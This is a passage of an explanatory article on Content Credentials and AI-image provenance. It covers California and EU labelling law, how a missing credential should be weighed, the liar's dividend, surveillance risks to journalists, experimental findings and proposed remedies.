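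Yet weak incentives don't explain everything. Pinterest read OpenAI's manifests but missed Google's because Google's were more complex, which looks like ordinary bad engineering. Google has also put a checking tool into the most widely used browser, which a company that wanted AI content to pass unnoticed would be unlikely to do. After the Indicator audit of October 2025, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, sensibly asked platforms to name any real technical obstacles they face so that others can help.

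X helped launch the CAI when it was still Twitter, but withdrew after Elon Musk bought it. When Parsons pitched the idea to him in 2023, Musk said, "That sounds like a good idea, we should probably do it." X has not rejoined, and the CAI can't compel it to because participation is voluntary.

### What the law now requires

California and the European Union have begun to replace the voluntary arrangement. California's AI Transparency Act deals with generators, platforms and cameras in turn.

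Since 2 August 2026, a company that offers a generator has had to embed a hidden record in every image, video and sound file the generator produces. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026), the record must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, so far as this is technically feasible and reasonable. The law at first applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. An amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold with immediate effect on 30 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), so the law now also covers small public generators.

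Platforms have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the law, which covers social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires them to detect provenance data, show clearly whether the data identify a file as AI-generated or as captured by a device, and let users inspect the details. They may not "knowingly strip" such data or a digital signature from uploads or downloads, to the extent that keeping them is technically feasible. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test would have faced questions about compliance.

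From 1 January 2028, makers of newly produced cameras, phones and voice recorders for sale in California must embed provenance data by default and give users the option to include it. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that state authorities can seek $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

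The act's platform duties don't depend on C2PA membership, so they should reach X. The act doesn't prescribe Content Credentials by name. Platforms only have to handle data that follow "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, which describes the C2PA's standard very well. They don't have to keep or display personal information, so a photographer who wants a credit line gains less from the act than a viewer who wants to know whether a camera took the picture. If an uploader deletes the manifest before posting the picture, the platform may have nothing to detect.

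Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form that allows others to detect it as artificial. It exempts tools that merely assist with standard editing. Those who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. In *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, the experts who chaired work on the EU's code of practice for marking said that the EU rules match California's provisions. But Article 50 has no counterpart to California's ban on stripping, so a platform that only hosts other people's videos can discard a generator's mark without breaching that article.

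## What a missing credential means and who gains from doubt

How informative a missing credential is depends on how many honest photographers sign their photos. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent", which is accurate enough for 2026 but may not remain so.

Whether a missing credential is a reason for suspicion depends on how many real images carry credentials. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 900 are real and 100 are fake. Thirty of the fakes reach the viewer with a credential declaring that AI made them, and the other 70 have no credential. If 5 per cent of the real images carry credentials, 855 don't, so 70 of the 925 images without credentials are fake, or about 8 per cent. That is below the 10 per cent share among all the images, so a missing credential gives no reason for suspicion. If 95 per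 cent of the real images carry credentials, only 45 don't, so 70 of the 115 images without credentials are fake, or about 61 per cent.

| Real images with credentials | Real images without | Fakes without | Fakes among all images without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 70 | 8% |
| 30% | 630 | 70 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 70 | 13% |
| 80% | 180 | 70 | 28% |
| 95% | 45 | 70 | 61% |

A missing credential is evidence that a picture is fake only once real images carry credentials more often than fakes do. In this example, that happens when more than 30 per cent of real images carry them. The evidence remains weak well beyond that point, and an unsigned picture is more likely fake than real only after about 92 per cent of real images carry credentials.

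The 45 real images still unsigned then look suspect, and they probably aren't a random sample. If 40 of them and 10 of the unsigned fakes come from a war zone where hardly anyone owns a signing camera, one in five unsigned images from there is fake, compared with three in five overall. Someone who wanted to discredit the real images would cite the overall rate, even though a careful investigator would use the local one. Software could make the same mistake. The World Privacy Forum warns that systems that use C2PA data to gauge trust can count its absence against a file.

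### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*, a paper they first circulated in 2018. They argued that as the public learns how convincingly AI can fabricate pictures and sound, a person caught on a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as fake. Even honest warnings about deepfakes help liars by making this excuse more believable.

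In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd that met her plane near Detroit. Thousands of people had been there, and plenty of other footage showed the same crowd, but his supporters could accept the claim without checking it.

A case from early 2026 is less clear. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a video surfaced of an earlier encounter between him and federal officers. Adam Rose, writing for the journalism non-profit Poynter (2026), described journalists scrambling to answer social media users who insisted that the video was AI-generated. Those users may have believed what they said, since AI-altered images based on real footage had also circulated after the killing. Sam Gregory said that "you just need to cast doubt," and his group, WITNESS (2026), says that the altered images became a tool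 for discrediting authentic evidence.

In July 2026 a fake photograph showed Senator Mitch McConnell on life support, and detection tools eventually identified it by its watermark. His office then released a genuine photograph. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that some tools found no trace of AI in the genuine photograph and others gave a low probability that it was AI-generated, but none could prove it was real. Content Credentials are supposed to provide that proof.

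### Would signing help the liar or the witness?

Supporters expect signed originals to stop people from dismissing real evidence as fake. In its own assessment of possible harms, the C2PA says credentials could be used to prevent this "liar's dividend" by making evidence of human-rights violations harder to dismiss.

WITNESS's *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019) contains an anecdote in favour of credentials. Twitter users had accused Muhammad Najem, a fifteen-year-old in Syria, of lying about where he was. He began recording with Truepic's app, which verified the time and place, and linked to the verification page when he posted an appeal to Trump. Al Jazeera and other networks then trusted the video enough to share it. The report doesn't record whether his accusers changed their minds.

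The same report, published a month after the CAI's launch, contains an early version of the opposing argument. It raises the question of what happens to people who cannot or do not want to produce a tick if viewers come to expect one on every picture. WITNESS feared a "ratchet effect", in which each new tool raises the standard of proof for people who can't safely use it. Gregory pointed out that these people had spent decades hearing that their footage was fake, and that "technologies of truth" could now be used to discredit them again.

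On this argument, opt-in signing gives a liar a new excuse. He can ask why a video has no credential, without having to show that anything in it is false or claim to know how someone faked it.

WITNESS (2022) describes its role as co-chair of the C2PA task force on threats and harms, and it still supports the project. The C2PA accepts much of the argument. Its harms assessment warns that the mere existence of credentials could raise expectations of forensic proof, and that someone might use them in court to "dismiss otherwise authentic content". It tells viewers that a missing credential is no reason to distrust a picture.

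Rose disagrees, although he also wants credentials to succeed. Once they become the norm, he writes, the absence of provenance data "will warn audiences to be skeptical". He counts this as a benefit. Supporters can't claim that benefit without accepting a drawback, because if a missing credential makes people doubt fakes, it will also make them doubt genuine pictures that lack one.

The optimistic prediction assumes that the damaging footage is signed, that its credential reaches viewers and that they believe it. Even then, a liar could cite Buchanan's forged Pixel photograph to cast doubt on the credential. The pessimistic prediction assumes that credentials become common enough for people to expect them, and that people treat a missing one as a bad sign despite advice not to. Neither set of conditions holds in 2026. Platforms show credentials so rarely that a liar gains little by pointing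 to a missing one.

With wider adoption, both predictions could come true. Liars would find it harder to call a recording fake if the witness's device had attached credentials, but they could cite the missing credentials to cast doubt on everyone else's recordings.

### Who would be left without credentials

Some people can't sign their content. The C2PA's assessment notes that signing tools may not run in pirated software and that some makers may restrict them to newer devices. Since version 2.0 of the specification, software has also had to be on the trust list to sign trusted claims, which the C2PA admits may raise barriers for individuals and small organisations. An earlier version of the assessment assumed that even with wide adoption, many vulnerable groups "do not or cannot use the specifications".

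Other people could sign but are afraid to. A witness may be using a disposable phone, or may fear what soldiers at a checkpoint will do if they find a verification app. Yemeni activists using Tella, an app for documenting abuses, told its developers they switched the metadata off completely because they were so frightened of being located.

Professional photographers face the same choice. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that news organisations deliberately give people going into hostile places cameras that don't support C2PA, because the manifest could help someone track them. As a result, "the most dangerous reporting arrives looking the least verified". In *Holding the Line*, a report on a workshop of journalists and technologists, Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ask how readers will react when such pictures appear beside signed ones in the same publication. Pictures from freelancers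 and social media raise the same problem.

WITNESS examined the danger through seven scenarios in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which around thirty experts reviewed. In one, which Masnick (2026) quotes in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, a documentary filmmaker gives her name and email address when she installs her editing software. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports. Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press-freedom group, but the file includes her name. She had never opened the advanced panel where she could have turned the setting off.

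Photographers who never give their names can still be exposed. Someone could map an activist's movements by collecting the stored manifests of their published work, which contain times, places and device details. A government could also make journalists register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, which WITNESS says would require no change to the specification. Neither scenario is a reported incident, but fear of them already affects which cameras newsrooms hand out.

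An article in Just Security calls the likely result "epistemic injustice". People documenting abuses have to prove that every clip is real, while those they accuse can simply call it fake.

### What the experiments found

The best evidence on the liar's dividend comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician saying something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another, the politician rallied supporters against opponents. In most of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response from the politician.

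Two of the experiments compared text with video. These were the changes in support for the politician, in standard deviations (a change of 0.2 counts as medium-sized in this field):

| Politician's statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Opponents are behind it | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant effect | +0.14 |

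In the 2021 text group, about 44 per cent of participants opposed the politician who gave no response, compared with 32 to 34 per cent when the politician made a false claim of misinformation.

The reassuringly weak results for video may no longer hold, because the fieldwork ended before today's video generators existed. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent, which may explain why one of the excuses began to work against video. The researchers also suggest that the second experiment's timing, just after the 2022 elections, made people more partisan. Some of the gap between text and video may have come from the wording, since politicians in the video groups alleged a deepfake while those in the text groups only denied a story.

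Schiff and colleagues found mixed effects on whether people believed the scandal, even where support for the politician rose. A signature can help show that a recording is genuine, but it can't do much about supporters who believe the recording and back the politician anyway. In another experiment, however, the team found that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's gain.

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested credentials themselves in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. Two of the five authors, including Andy Parsons, worked at Adobe. The researchers showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed with seven images and two videos. Participants rated on five-point scales how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts again with an icon on each that opened the history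 of the image or video.

The provenance histories helped people recognize deception. For misleading composite images, average trust fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points and agreement with the false claim by 0.82 to 0.92. But ratings of honest posts barely changed when none of the histories in the feed had problems. The histories mostly reduced confidence in fakes, whereas a credential has to increase confidence in something real to defeat a liar's denial.

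About half the participants saw a feed in which some histories were marked "incomplete" or "invalid". A genuine news picture marked incomplete lost 0.48 points of trust compared with the same picture with a normal history. Another genuine news picture, marked invalid, lost 1.13 points. An incomplete history can have an innocent cause, such as an edit in older software, but participants took a faulty history to mean that something was wrong with the picture. Posts with normal histories gained 0.08 points of trust when other posts in the feed had faulty ones.

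This is the closest evidence for the pessimistic prediction. It isn't conclusive, because every post in the second round had an icon, so nobody judged a picture without a credential. An explicit warning is also much easier to notice than a missing credential.

### When only AI content has a label

Labelling some AI content can also lead people to wrongly infer that unlabelled content is real, a mistake known as implied authenticity. Lynch and Hanna of Google call it "the implied truth effect" and give it as a reason not to simply sort pictures into AI and not AI.

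The phrase "implied truth effect" comes from research on fact-checking that Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published in 2020. In an experiment with 5,271 people, putting warnings on some false headlines made the others seem more accurate. In a second experiment, 1,568 people were asked about sharing headlines, and marking some true headlines as verified eliminated the effect and even slightly reversed it. The reversal hints that unmarked items are at a disadvantage when others have a mark of approval, although a headline verified by a fact-checker is very different from a photograph signed by a camera.

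Explaining how the labels work may not remove the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which the effect persisted after participants had been given an explanation. It also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if participants thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. Much as in the worked example above, people's beliefs about the whole collection changed how they judged a single item.

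Other recent work focuses more on labelled content than on the unlabelled content around it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of UK adults, half of whom saw a text labelled as AI-generated. The label made the text seem less accurate but had limited wider effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which labels reduced trust even in true headlines, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. It also notes that an earlier study of image labels used only misleading AI images, so that study couldn't show how labels affect harmless AI images or how people treat real photographs used to mislead.

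None of these experiments tests the opt-in claim directly. A direct test would show people genuine footage without a credential, vary how many of the surrounding items had one, and let the accused politician point to the missing credential. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, proposes a similar test that would follow one file from its creation to a dispute, introduce a problem such as a missing record, and check whether the decision changes as it should. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that opt-in signing helps liars remains a reasonable inference from related findings.

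### Proposed remedies

Google labels ordinary photographs too, to counter implied authenticity. The Pixel 10's camera app attaches credentials to every JPEG photo, whereas Samsung's phones attached them only to photos edited with AI. Lynch and Hanna want people to distinguish media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without it.

This is a better distinction than "AI" and "not AI". A viewer who sees credentials on camera photographs has less reason to assume that everything unlabelled is real. But the distinction also puts a genuine video from an old phone in the same category as an undeclared fake. Google's remedy for implied authenticity could therefore worsen the opt-in problem, especially once most genuine pictures carry credentials.

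Another proposal is to give no verdict when the evidence is weak. In August 2024, PetaPixel's *Social Media Platforms Are Trying to Prove Fake Images the Wrong Way* argued that platforms should mark verified pictures and say nothing about the rest. Facebook had just labelled a genuine photograph of the attempt on Trump's life as fake, after someone circulated a version in which the Secret Service agents were smiling. Microsoft's researchers likewise suggested that public tools could leave out low-confidence results.

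Showing no mark would prevent that kind of false accusation, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that it would do less harm to genuine pictures than an "incomplete" mark. PetaPixel promised that such a system would never label a fake as real, but the Pixel forgery later showed that this went too far. Showing no mark also can't stop people from noticing a missing tick once most pictures have one.

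The remaining approach is to reduce the number of honest people who go without credentials. Google gives every Pixel photo its own key and certificate, so nobody can use them to link two pictures to the same phone. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer who documents abuses for a news agency and wants to disclose the agency but not their own name. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer either, in case a government forces it to reveal who took the picture. He explores signing methods that range from pseudonymous to fully anonymous.

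These methods could help people who are afraid to sign, as long as the location and other details in the manifest don't give them away. They don't help a witness whose phone can't sign. A newsroom can still check that witness's footage by other means and publish it under its own signature, but readers would then have to trust the newsroom about where the footage came from.
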